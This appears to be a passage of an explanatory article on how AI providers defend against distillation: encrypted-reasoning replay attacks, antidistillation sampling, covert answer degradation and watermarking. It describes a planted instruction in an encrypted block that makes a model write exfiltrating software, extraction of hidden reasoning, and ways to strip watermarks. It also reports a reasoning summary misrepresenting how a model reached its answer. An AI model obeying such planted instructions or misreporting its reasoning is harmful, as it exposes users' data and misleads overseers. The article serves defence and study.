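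Most of the models tested were vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 was an exception because none of the other Claude models tested would read its encrypted reasoning blocks. This method therefore wouldn't have given Moonshot the reasoning of Fable 5, which the White House accused the company of distilling to make Kimi K3. It could have exposed the reasoning of the Claude Opus models that Anthropic says Moonshot targeted.

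The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered ones, so they ran the models on 120 programming problems and compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported and used for billing. The two numbers were close for most problems. This doesn't prove that the recovered text was accurate, but a weaker model that was summarizing or inventing the reasoning would be unlikely to match the length so often. Some recovered traces also contained passwords and personal details that the weaker model couldn't have got from anywhere else.

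The attack would have been cheap to use for distillation. The researchers estimated that recovering 10,000 long traces would cost about $720, not counting the cost of producing them. A distiller who found encrypted blocks in other people's published logs would avoid the production cost too, and wouldn't need to send the stronger model any requests. A provider watching only that model for suspicious activity would therefore miss the extraction.

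Replayed blocks made two other attacks possible. In one, the researchers asked a model an acceptable question about car theft. Its answer was harmless, but the recovered reasoning described how thieves steal particular cars. In the other, they hid a malicious instruction in a block and added the block to an unrelated conversation about editing a presentation. The model wrote the editing software the user wanted, but the software also uploaded the presentation to an attacker's server. The user couldn't have spotted the instruction, because it appeared only in the encrypted reasoning.

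The researchers told the providers about the attack before publishing their paper in August. All the providers acknowledged the report and added protections, and the published attack no longer works.

### The campaign against OpenAI in July 2026

Others were already exploiting the flaw. On 30 September, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped a large effort to extract its models' reasoning. It stressed that the operators "did not break our encryption" or access stored conversations.

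*OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. The group had grown to over 15,000 users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. As in the researchers' attack, the operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had a model reveal it in another.

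OpenAI called the method "novel", although Green had told the company in May that its servers accepted blocks from other conversations and accounts. The campaign started about a month after his post and before the August paper came out. Nothing published shows whether the operators got the idea from Green or discovered the flaw themselves.

The users sent an average of about four requests each over those two days, so limits on individual accounts wouldn't have stopped them. If every request had produced a complete trace, the operators would have collected 16,000, far fewer than the millions of exchanges in the campaigns against Claude, but s1 needed only 1,000. OpenAI hasn't said how many requests succeeded.

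OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. It published no evidence for this and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". It also said it didn't know whether all the activity was connected. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning and, unlike OpenAI, described its evidence. That earlier accusation doesn't confirm that Moonshot was responsible this time.

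The August paper added to the suspicion by reporting similarities between Claude's recovered reasoning and text from Kimi K3, although it said these didn't prove distillation. Joachim Schaeffer, a co-author, said in The Stack's *Stolen valor* that it would be a big deal if any laboratory could train on the raw reasoning of leading models.

OpenAI banned the accounts involved, tightened its checks on new accounts and fixed the flaw that let users move reasoning between conversations. It said that other companies' models had the same flaw and that it had shared what it knew with industry groups.

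### Secrets in published conversations

The flaw also affected ordinary users. Programmers often publish complete records of their work with AI agents, for example so that others can check a research result. These records may include the encrypted blocks. Because the blocks worked from any account, a stranger could download a record and recover the reasoning in it.

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 published sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and data. They decoded 315,320 blocks from these sessions and used an AI model to search them for private information. Only 0.3 percent of the blocks contained any, but a session typically has dozens of blocks, so 4.9 percent of the sessions exposed at least one real sensitive item.

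Some of the sessions came from tests with invented people and accounts. In real users' sessions, the researchers found 62 API keys (which software uses to log in to a service), 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private encryption keys. They also found 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal email addresses. They deleted the secrets after counting them.

Of the 704 private items that the researchers recovered from the reasoning in real users' sessions, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the same conversation, so anyone could have found them without exploiting the flaw. The other 64 appeared only in the encrypted reasoning. Users had probably deleted some of these from the readable text before publishing it, and the model may have retrieved others from its memory of earlier conversations.

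The users couldn't have checked the reasoning for those 64 items, because software that removes names and passwords can't search an encrypted block. They also couldn't edit out part of a block without making the tag invalid, so their only safe option was to delete every block.

Asking an AI agent to remove secrets from a conversation could create another copy of them, because the agent had to find the secrets and sometimes listed them in its hidden reasoning. In one published session, a user asked an agent to prepare software for release. The visible task was to remove the API keys, but the encrypted reasoning repeated them in full.

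Private records may contain more secrets than the published ones because people are less careful with files they don't expect to share, though the researchers didn't test this. Companies that keep such records could be breaking privacy rules without knowing what is in them.

Protecting new blocks doesn't automatically protect old ones already online. The researchers recommend that providers stop accepting any block encrypted with the old keys. This would also prevent customers from resuming old conversations, so the paper suggests a transition period in which customers could prove a conversation was theirs and get new blocks for it. Users whose passwords have appeared in published sessions should still change them, because someone may already have recovered them.

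### How to stop replays

The most direct fix is to keep the reasoning on the provider's servers and send the customer only a random reference number, which contains no information about the reasoning. The provider would still need to check that the right customer was using the number. This requires more storage and a more complicated service, and it doesn't suit customers who want the provider to keep nothing.

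The alternative is to keep sending encrypted blocks but bind each one to its original context, so that it works nowhere else. A provider can do this by putting details of the context in the associated data. Each binding stops a different kind of replay:

| Binding | Replay it blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| User | A block from someone else's account | A colleague can't continue the conversation from another account with its reasoning intact |
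| Conversation | A block moved to another conversation, even by the same user | The provider needs a special procedure for customers who split a conversation into two |
| Model | A block given to a different model | A customer who switches models loses the earlier reasoning |
| History | A block placed after invented, altered or reordered messages | Editing or shortening a conversation can make later blocks unusable |

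Binding to the user is the easiest, because the server already identifies the account behind each request. It would have stopped strangers from reading the reasoning in published sessions, but not a distiller from reading blocks produced through their own account, so providers also need at least some of the other bindings.

Panfilov and colleagues propose combining several bindings in a chain. They use a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing the text changes the fingerprint. If rₙ is the reasoning in one block, the associated data of the next block would include

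aₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ conversation ‖ H(rₙ ‖ s₂) ‖ s₁)

The symbol ‖ means that the items are joined, and s₁ and s₂ are salts, extra values that make it harder to guess the text behind a fingerprint.

Suppose a conversation contains three blocks. The second carries a fingerprint based on the first, and the third carries one based on the second. If someone copies the third block into a new conversation, the block before it is missing or different, so the server calculates a different fingerprint. The tag then doesn't match, and the server rejects the copied block.

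A strict chain would often break in ordinary use. When a conversation gets too long for the model to process, software may remove or summarize older parts, which is called compaction. If compaction removes the second block, the server can no longer verify the third.

The researchers' solution is to arrange the fingerprints in a tree. With four blocks, the server combines the fingerprints h₁ and h₂ into one, and h₃ and h₄ into another. It then combines the two results into a single fingerprint for the whole conversation:

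H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

If compaction removes the first two blocks, the server needs to keep only H(h₁ ‖ h₂) to verify the others. The provider still has to store some data, but much less than the complete reasoning.

The chain doesn't bind a block to a model, so that customers can switch to a cheaper model partway through a conversation. A weaker model can therefore still receive a stronger model's reasoning, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker could try to make it reveal that reasoning by replaying a whole conversation in order. Extraction is harder on a large scale because the attacker needs the entire conversation instead of one block. The paper also suggests that providers could refuse to pass reasoning between models, which would close the gap but be less convenient.

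The paper also suggests that a server should never accept the same block twice. This seems impractical for many current services, because the customer's software normally resends the whole conversation, including earlier blocks, with every request. A provider would need to change that arrangement first.

OpenAI has adopted a form of history binding. According to O'Shei, the API discards later reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message. OpenAI also checks the instructions a model sends to outside tools, such as search terms, because reasoning could leak there instead of in the model's answer.

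Compaction needs protection too. In October, Becker (2026) reported in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* that compaction had provided another way to extract OpenAI's reasoning on a large scale.

### How well OpenAI's new defences work

In November, OpenAI published the results of an internal test that compared GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers tried to make each model reveal its hidden reasoning, either from earlier requests or from the one it was answering. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

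| Reasoning that the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The figures for earlier requests are averages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). DoNews's *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a Chinese news flash, reports that the test used six attack models. It credits the improvement to several measures, including training the model to resist attacks, filtering requests and answers, and separating conversations from one another. The results don't show how much each measure contributed.

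Blocking the published attack evidently wasn't enough to protect the models' reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the providers had blocked that attack, yet more than half the attempts to get the model's earlier reasoning succeeded.

The improvement is large, but a low success rate can still yield a lot of data if the attacker makes enough attempts. At a rate of 0.9 percent, a distiller would need about 111,000 requests to obtain 1,000 traces, compared with about 4,400 at the old rate. For reasoning from earlier requests, the number would rise from about 1,900 to 500,000. Alibaba's campaign against Claude reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so a large company could send even 500,000 requests, though OpenAI would be much more likely to notice them. A skilled attacker might also do much better than the average of 0.9 percent.

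Anthropic reports a reduction of around 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers harvest, which *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes as a fall in suspected extraction. This figure leaves out any extraction that Anthropic fails to recognise. In OpenAI's test, the tester knows about every attempt, but the test may not include the methods that real distillers use. The two companies' percentages therefore measure different things and can't show whose defences are better.

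### Why encryption can't hide reasoning completely

Even a perfect binding would only ensure that a block reaches the right model in the right conversation. That model has to receive the reasoning as readable text to use it, and might then repeat some of it in an answer, either by mistake or in response to a clever request. Panfilov and colleagues therefore describe encrypted reasoning as "semi-hidden" at best.

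Training can make disclosure much rarer, as OpenAI's results suggest, but it doesn't guarantee secrecy the way encryption does. Someone without the key has practically no chance of decrypting a properly encrypted block, however many times they try. A model that discloses its reasoning in 0.2 percent of attempts will probably do so eventually if the attempts continue, so customers shouldn't rely on a reasoning block to keep a password secret.

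Providers could avoid storing or sending reasoning by deleting it after each answer, and some already offer this. Deletion would remove the block that outsiders can copy and the secrets that users can't see. But the model would lose its earlier working, which could make long tasks slower and less reliable. The model could still disclose the reasoning behind its current answer before the provider deleted it.

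### Should users be able to read the reasoning?

Hiding reasoning from distillers also hides it from the people who use the model. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them when an AI agent works on its own for a long time. The reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong, though it isn't completely reliable. Someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes important files, instead of finding out afterwards from its actions.

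Panfilov and colleagues found that some summaries, which should reduce this problem, were misleading. When Claude Opus 4.8 answered a geometry problem from a 2025 mathematics competition, the summary described a methodical solution that began with the lengths of the triangles' sides. In the recovered trace, the model first identified the problem as a known competition question and gave the correct answer, 60, before working anything out. A user who read only the summary would have thought the model had solved the problem from scratch.

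Some of the reasoning recovered from GPT models was hard to understand because it had broken sentences and missing words. A fluent summary can make such reasoning look more orderly than it was.

The researchers report finding a considerable number of misleading summaries but give no rate. They also recovered the traces indirectly, so some of the strange wording could be the weaker model's mistakes. The geometry example is harder to explain that way, because the recovered trace's account of how the model reached its answer is completely different from the summary's. The example suggests that a summary can't replace the trace when someone needs to know whether a model solved a problem or only remembered the solution.

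The researchers think that, if safety were the only concern, providers should let users read the full reasoning. Many more people, not just a few safety researchers, could then look for signs of misbehaviour. Users could also find private information and planted instructions, which they cannot see in an encrypted block.

There are also safety arguments for hiding the reasoning. The car-theft example shows that reasoning can contain harmful details that the answer leaves out. If users could read everything, developers would face pressure to train models to produce more presentable reasoning, which might make it a less accurate guide to what the models do. Publishing the traces would also help distillers copy dangerous skills along with useful ones.

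As a compromise, the researchers suggest that providers consider no longer encrypting the reasoning of older models. This would harm a provider less than exposing its newest model's reasoning, especially once freely available models have caught up with the old one. Outside researchers could study large numbers of real traces and check how often summaries misrepresent them. But people who rely on the newest models to work unsupervised would still depend on the provider's summaries.

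## Changing a model's outputs so that they teach a student less

A provider can hide its model's reasoning, but customers must still be able to read the answers. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to alter the teacher's outputs so that a customer still gets a good answer, while a student that trains on many such answers learns little or even gets worse. Most of this protection disappears when the distiller does a little more than train on the outputs as received. The first results were encouraging, but the tests did not cover this case.

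### How antidistillation sampling works

Savani, Trockman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced the best-known method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A language model often has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and some are worse for a student to learn from. Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher produce those more often.

To do this, the provider has to estimate how much each possible token would harm a student. It doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It also chooses a set of problems that it wants students to do badly on. The proxy's loss on these problems, written ℓ, is higher when the proxy does worse.

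Suppose the proxy trains on one token x from the teacher. The training step moves the proxy's weights θ a small distance in the direction that makes x more likely:

θ⁺ = θ + η ∇ln p(x; θ)

Here p(x; θ) is the probability the proxy gives to x, η sets the size of the step, and ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. The harm from the step is the rise in the loss:

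Δ(x) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ)

Calculating Δ directly is impractical. The provider would need a separate training step and a full test of the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher wrote a single token. But when the step is small, Δ(x) is close to

η × [∇ℓ(θ) · ∇ln p(x; θ)]

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the two gradients can swap roles. The product gives the change in the loss when training makes x more likely. It also gives the change in ln p(x) when the weights move in the direction that raises the loss. The second version is much cheaper to calculate, because the same movement of the weights serves for every token.

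The provider therefore keeps two copies of the proxy. One is the original. The other has taken one small step of size ε in the direction g = ∇ℓ(θ), which makes it slightly worse at the chosen problems. Comparing the two gives the estimate:

Δ̂(x) = [ln p(x; θ + εg) − ln p(x; θ)] / ε

If the worse copy gives x a higher probability than the original does, training on x would probably make a student worse too. Each copy has to run only once to give the estimate for the whole vocabulary. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

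exp(ln p_T(x)/τ + λΔ̂(x))

where p_T(x) is the teacher's usual probability, τ is the temperature and λ is the strength of the defence. If λ is zero, the teacher writes as it normally would.

Suppose the teacher is partway through a maths solution and could write either "so" or "then". The temperature is 1, ε is 0.01 and λ is 0.2, and the other numbers are also invented:

| | "so" | "then" |
|---|---|---|
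| Teacher's usual probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Original proxy's probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Worse copy's probability | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Estimated harm, Δ̂ | −2.02 | +1.98 |
| Teacher's new probability | 0.40 | 0.60 |

For "so", the estimate is (ln 0.49 − ln 0.50) / 0.01 = −2.02. Multiplying by λ gives −0.404, which multiplies the teacher's probability of "so" by 0.67. The probability of "then" grows by a factor of 1.49. Once the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the teacher is more likely to choose "then", and a customer reading the solution would hardly notice the change.

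The same adjustment does more damage where only one token is right. If the teacher gives the correct digit a probability of 0.999 and a wrong one 0.001, the adjustment raises the wrong digit's probability to about 0.0022. In a solution with 100 such digits, this lowers the chance of getting them all right from 90 to 80 percent. The provider therefore can't raise λ very far without making its own model worse.

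### What the protection costs the teacher

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight teacher that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and a proxy and a student with about 3 billion weights each. The proxy and the student came from different companies' model families, yet the altered text still harmed the student. This matters because a real provider would have to guess what kind of model the distiller was training.

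The researchers compared antidistillation sampling with raising the teacher's temperature, which makes its choices more random and its text less useful for training. To leave the student worse than it was before distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher's accuracy dropped to 20 percent. Antidistillation sampling could do the same harm with the teacher's accuracy at 70 percent.

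In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same models at milder settings and found that the defence reduced the student's accuracy much more than the teacher's. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the teacher's accuracy fell from 87 to 82 percent and the student's from 57 to 34 percent. On MATH, the set of harder competition problems from which MATH500 comes, the teacher's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point and the student's from 15 to 9 percent.

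Running the two proxy copies alongside the teacher also increased computing time. The teacher took 2.9 times as long to write its GSM8K answers and 3.9 times as long to write its MATH answers. The overhead would presumably be smaller for a commercial model hundreds of times larger than its proxy, but a very small proxy might poorly predict how a serious rival's model learns.

### Other ways to alter the text

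Antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's output as it is generated. A provider can instead change the finished text, most simply by summarising it. The large providers already return summaries of their models' reasoning, but a distiller can use these to rebuild traces good enough to train on.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes keeping the full trace but rewriting it. One version instructs a second model to reword the trace so that it stays useful to a reader but is less useful for training. The other uses an optimisation procedure to search directly for changes that make the trace teach a student less. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can considerably reduce the quality of the reasoning.

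Rewriting also makes a trace less useful for checking on the model, because the rewritten version is no longer what the model wrote. Antidistillation sampling is better here because the teacher continues from each altered token, so the trace is the model's real working, even if the defence has made that working worse.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026) disturbs the style and structure of the teacher's solutions. Javaheri and colleagues had warned that defences based on subtle patterns in text often fail once somebody rephrases it. Here, running the GSM8K solutions through paraphrasing software did not restore the student's performance. Rewriting by a capable language model is a harder test, because it can change a text much more thoroughly than such software.

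According to Allouah and colleagues, a provider using a design called DOGe retrains only the teacher's last layer, so that the teacher's outputs differ as much as possible from what a proxy student would write. The retrained teacher runs at its normal speed. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) adapts the calculation behind antidistillation sampling to leave a detectable pattern in the student instead of harming it.

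### Distillers who adapt

The early tests of these defences used a passive student that received one answer to each question, weighted every answer equally in training, and was not trained further afterwards. A company that has spent heavily on collecting data would probably use it more carefully.

Allouah and colleagues, who work at Stanford and two other institutions, describe the contest as a game. The provider moves first by choosing how to alter the teacher's answers. The distiller sees the altered answers and moves second by choosing how much weight to give each one in training. If v(x, y) is the benefit to a student of training on answer y to question x, the game is

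min (over altered teachers) max (over the distiller's weightings) of the average v(x, y)

The altered teacher must stay close to the original, or customers would leave. The distiller can favour some of the answers it receives but can't invent new ones, so its weighting must stay close to those answers. The paper measures closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

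Against a fixed distiller, the provider's best response is to multiply the original probability of each answer by exp(−b·v), where v measures how instructive the answer is. This makes the most instructive answers rarer. Against a fixed provider, the distiller's best response is to multiply the probability of each released answer by exp(a·v), which gives the most instructive answers more weight. The numbers a and b depend on the two limits. If the provider estimates v from gradients, as Savani and colleagues did, its best response is essentially antidistillation sampling. The method is therefore a good defense against a fixed distiller, but the original tests did not include a distiller that reweights the answers in response.

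The second move works because the defence leaves some altered solutions clear and correct while making others useless, and the adaptive student learns mostly from the good ones. One useless solution in the paper starts sensibly and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over.

The game also led the researchers to a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts. It treats an answer as valuable to a distiller if the teacher is much more likely to write it than the proxy is. The provider's best response is then to blend the two models' probabilities:

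p(x) ∝ p_T(x)^(1−γ) × p_P(x)^γ

Here p_P is the proxy's probability and γ sets the proxy's influence. The blended teacher avoids text that only the stronger model would have produced. This method requires running one proxy once per token.

The researchers compared the defences at similar levels of teacher accuracy:

| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Writing time |
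|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5, so adapting removed nearly four-fifths of the protection. The provider gave up 5 points of its own accuracy for that 5-point reduction. On MATH, adapting cut the protection from 6 points to about 2, and results varied enough across the three runs that the remaining 2 could be chance. The adaptive student only reweighted answers it already had, so a distiller who also asked more questions or edited the text could probably recover more.

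Product-of-Experts did no better at stopping the adaptive student on MATH and slightly better on GSM8K, but it was faster and left the reasoning easier to follow. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the traces on whether a reader could identify and check each step. A person who graded 30 of the traces without knowing their origin mostly agreed with Claude.

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich similarly argue that nobody can call a defence effective without specifying how many requests the distiller can make, how many different questions the distiller has, and which features the API offers. In their tests of antidistillation sampling, simple processing of the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. With twice as many requests as questions, the student recovered almost completely at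 the weaker settings.

Limiting requests to stop a distiller from retrying would also affect honest customers. Libon and colleagues point out that the defence makes the teacher wrong more often, so these customers have to ask again too. Any limit that lets them get correct answers lets a distiller retry just as often, and a stronger defence requires the provider to allow more retries.

Javaheri and colleagues tested what happens when the distiller follows distillation with reinforcement learning. They altered a small teacher's outputs at three strengths, which reduced its accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent of its original level. Immediately after distillation, students trained on the altered text did worse than one trained on normal text. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared at the two lower strengths. These students also did better than one that had skipped distillation,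 so training on the altered text still helped them. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, and it made the teacher nearly useless to anyone. The student had only half a billion weights. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model of the size a rival laboratory would train.

Savani and colleagues don't appear to have replied to these criticisms. They had presented antidistillation sampling as a proof of concept that they hoped to keep refining. Savani also co-wrote *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which came out a month before the Stanford paper and addresses a related weakness, that a distiller may notice the altered text and discard it. It also treats the problem as a game, but limits how detectable the changes can be. The defence makes a few changes, only at the steps on which the rest of a solution depends. The paper finds a trade-off between harming the student and staying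 hidden, and reports that the method fails when the reasoning lacks the kinds of steps it targets. Libon and colleagues note that a defence can be hard to recognise without being hard to break.

### Altering answers only for suspected distillers

The defences above would normally affect every customer. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA, and FBI recommend a narrower approach, in which providers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. According to CyberInsider, the agencies suggest that providers consider this when they are highly confident in their suspicions. A provider could reduce the depth of the model's reasoning or pass the request to a weaker model.

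Providers have a practical reason to change outputs secretly. A distiller who loses an account can open another, as Alibaba did after Anthropic's bans, but one who doesn't realise that the answers have changed may waste time and money training on them.

However, some of the suspects will be honest customers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. Its detection system catches 90 percent of the distillers and flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 900 distillers and 999 honest customers, so more than half of the people who get altered answers will have done nothing wrong. The provider can demand stronger evidence before it acts, but then it will miss more distillers.

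Altered answers can reach innocent people even when the provider identifies the right account. For example, if Anthropic had degraded the answers that Moonshot was passing on to its customers, Kimi users would have received the degraded answers.

If a provider secretly gives worse answers to a customer it wrongly suspects of distillation, that customer keeps paying full price for the advertised model and may rely on those answers at work. A customer whose account is closed at least knows about it and can complain. The provider can't warn wrongly suspected customers without also warning the distillers. It could state in its terms that it sometimes limits answers, which would be more honest but wouldn't help those customers.

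How serious the deception is depends on the alteration. A weaker model's answer is still meant to help the user, whereas a deliberate error in a legal or medical answer could harm someone. The measures CyberInsider describes are the milder kind, but the advice to alter responses "subtly" could cover both kinds.

Distillers may also be better than honest customers at spotting the changes. The agencies report that distillers run quality checks to detect countermeasures. An ordinary customer with one question about a tax return has nothing to compare the answer with, so a subtle alteration could mislead the customer even if distillers detect it.

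An open refusal avoids this problem. Claude Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity requests, which discouraged Zhipu, are an example. Javaheri and colleagues consider the loss of usefulness acceptable for such a dangerous subject. Honest security researchers are refused too, but they know it and can look for help elsewhere.

### What providers have deployed

No publicly known deployed measure resembles antidistillation sampling. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any company secretly degrades its answers to suspected distillers, because the measure depends on nobody noticing.

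Anthropic accidentally revealed a less conventional defence in March 2026, when it leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak exposed the software around the model but not the model's weights. Libon and colleagues describe a feature in the code that makes Anthropic's API add descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions without telling the user. A rival that trained a student on recorded sessions would teach it about tools that don't exist.

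Tenki, a company that sells automated code review, calls the aim defensible but objects to the method, because the fake descriptions go into the same instructions that guide the agent's work for honest users. The leaked code doesn't show that the fake descriptions caused any mistakes. The feature could also be turned on or off, so its presence in the code doesn't show how many sessions it affected.

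Anthropic has publicly described another measure, which rewrites an agent's connector text. This is the short comments an agent often writes between tool uses, such as what it has found and what it will try next, and it can teach a student how to work through a long task. On Fable 5, a smaller Claude model replaces each comment of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog rud.is's account of the company's report.

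This caused trouble for some honest customers. Matrix's *Fable 5 as an agent*, a developer's post, reports that an agent's visible replies began disappearing within hours of the model's launch in June. The API was returning a summary of each missing reply, labelled as part of the model's reasoning, so the developer's software had no ordinary text to show. Anthropic and Amazon hadn't kept the change secret, but the developer learned of it only by investigating the fault and eventually finding the explanation in Amazon's user guide for its cloud service.

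According to rud.is, Anthropic tested its summaries by training base models on records of real use. The company counts a distillation attack as successful if the distiller collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the student improves on tests of high-risk skills. With the summaries in place, students gained clearly less in coding and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed. Javaheri and colleagues note that these tests left out later reinforcement learning. In its report, Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

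## Watermarks and statistical tests that show a model was distilled

A provider whose defences fail may still be able to show that a rival trained on its model's answers. It can watermark the answers in advance and look for the watermark in the rival's model, or it can compare how the two models write. A watermark gives much stronger evidence, but neither method shows how the rival got the answers.

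### How a green-list watermark works

The best-known text watermark, designed by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before the model writes each token. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that software hashes the last few tokens and uses the result to seed a random choice of green tokens. The provider adds a secret key to the calculation so that nobody else can reproduce the lists. The provider also chooses γ, the fraction of the vocabulary that is green, and δ, the amount added to the logit of every green token, which makes the model pick green tokens more often.

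With δ = 3, each green token becomes about 20 times more likely relative to the red ones. If γ is 0.25 and all tokens are equally likely before the watermark is applied, the model picks a green one 87 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. If a red token starts with a probability of 0.999, the model still picks it at least 98 percent of the time. The watermark therefore shows up mainly where many wordings are possible, though a strong one can cause errors in text that must be exact, such as arithmetic.

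To test a text, the owner recalculates the green list at each position and counts the green tokens, which requires the key but not the model. If G of the T tokens are green, then

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. With γ = 0.25 and 1,000 tokens, chance gives 250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 × 1,000) = 13.7. A count of 300 gives z = 50/13.7 = 3.65. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 7,600 tests, which is a p-value of 0.00013.

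### Students pick up the watermark

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student trained on watermarked text also leans towards green tokens. The student never receives the key, but if the teacher often wrote a certain green token after a certain pair of tokens, the student learns that pattern like any other.

The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write about 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, or 14 million tokens. The watermark used γ = 0.25, δ = 3 and green lists that depended on the two preceding tokens. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model on six mixtures of this text and unmarked text, with the watermarked share ranging from 0 to 100 percent. The watermark made little difference to the student's scores on standard tests.

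The student's lean is faint. It also appears only after pairs of tokens that were in the training data, because the green lists for different pairs are unrelated. The researchers therefore scored hundreds of thousands of tokens and concentrated on pairs that the teacher's watermarked text was likely to contain. The table shows how much of the student's training data had to be watermarked for the test to work:

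| What the owner knows | With the student's weights | With only the student's text |
|---|---|---|
| Which answers the distiller collected | 1% (p < 10⁻³⁰) | 1% (p < 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Only what the teacher's answers are generally like | 5% (p < 10⁻⁵) | About 10% (p < 10⁻⁵) |

The second row is more realistic, since an owner can't be sure which answers a distiller took through thousands of false accounts. The text-only test needed roughly 10,000 queries to the student, which a large company could easily afford.

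### Why repeated text must be removed first

The formula for z assumes that tokens are independent draws, which repetition violates. Suppose a model that has never seen watermarked text writes 1,000 tokens, and 50 of them are the last word of the same stock phrase. The green list at that point in the phrase is always the same, so if the word is green once, it is green all 50 times. About 237 of the other 950 tokens are green by chance. The total of 287 gives z = 2.7, so one repeated word can make the model look as if it was trained on watermarked text.

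Sander and colleagues therefore counted each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. The test still produced false positives because they were prompting the student with watermarked text, and a model that copies phrases from its prompt also copies the green tokens. The text-only test gave average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for students that had never trained on watermarked text. When the researchers also skipped combinations whose preceding tokens appeared in the prompt, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

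### Students that shed the watermark

Sander and colleagues tried to remove the watermark by training the student again on human-written text. In a student whose original training data was 10 percent watermarked, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence of the watermark.

Distillers can make an inherited watermark much harder to detect by targeting it directly. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained students on 200,000 answers from a model made by Zhipu, where some of the researchers worked. Ordinary paraphrasing of the training text weakened a green-list watermark but did not always remove it. In one setting, paraphrasing raised the p-value for 30,000 tokens from about 10⁻⁷⁸ to 10⁻⁷, while two methods that targeted the watermark raised it to 0.74 and just over 0.01. Both methods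 kept the p-value above 0.01 in every setting tested, and with one of them the student performed about as well as a student trained with no attempt to remove the watermark.

Some watermarks do not carry over to the student. A student learns less of the watermark when the green list depends on more preceding tokens, because each combination of tokens recurs less often in the training data. When the list depended on three preceding tokens, Pan and colleagues could not detect the watermark in a million tokens of the student's text. SynthID-Text, a different design that Google DeepMind has built into its Gemini chatbots, was undetectable with only two. A provider can use fewer preceding tokens to help the student learn the pattern, but the added repetition also makes the pattern easier for a distiller to discover.

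### Marks designed to survive distillation

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* proposes a mark that students learn more readily. An ordinary green-list watermark gives every green token the same boost, including tokens that a student would almost never write. The fingerprint uses a proxy student to decide how large each boost should be. If q is the proxy's probability for a token and L is its total probability for all green tokens, the adjustment is

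q(1 − L) for a green token, and −qL for a red one.

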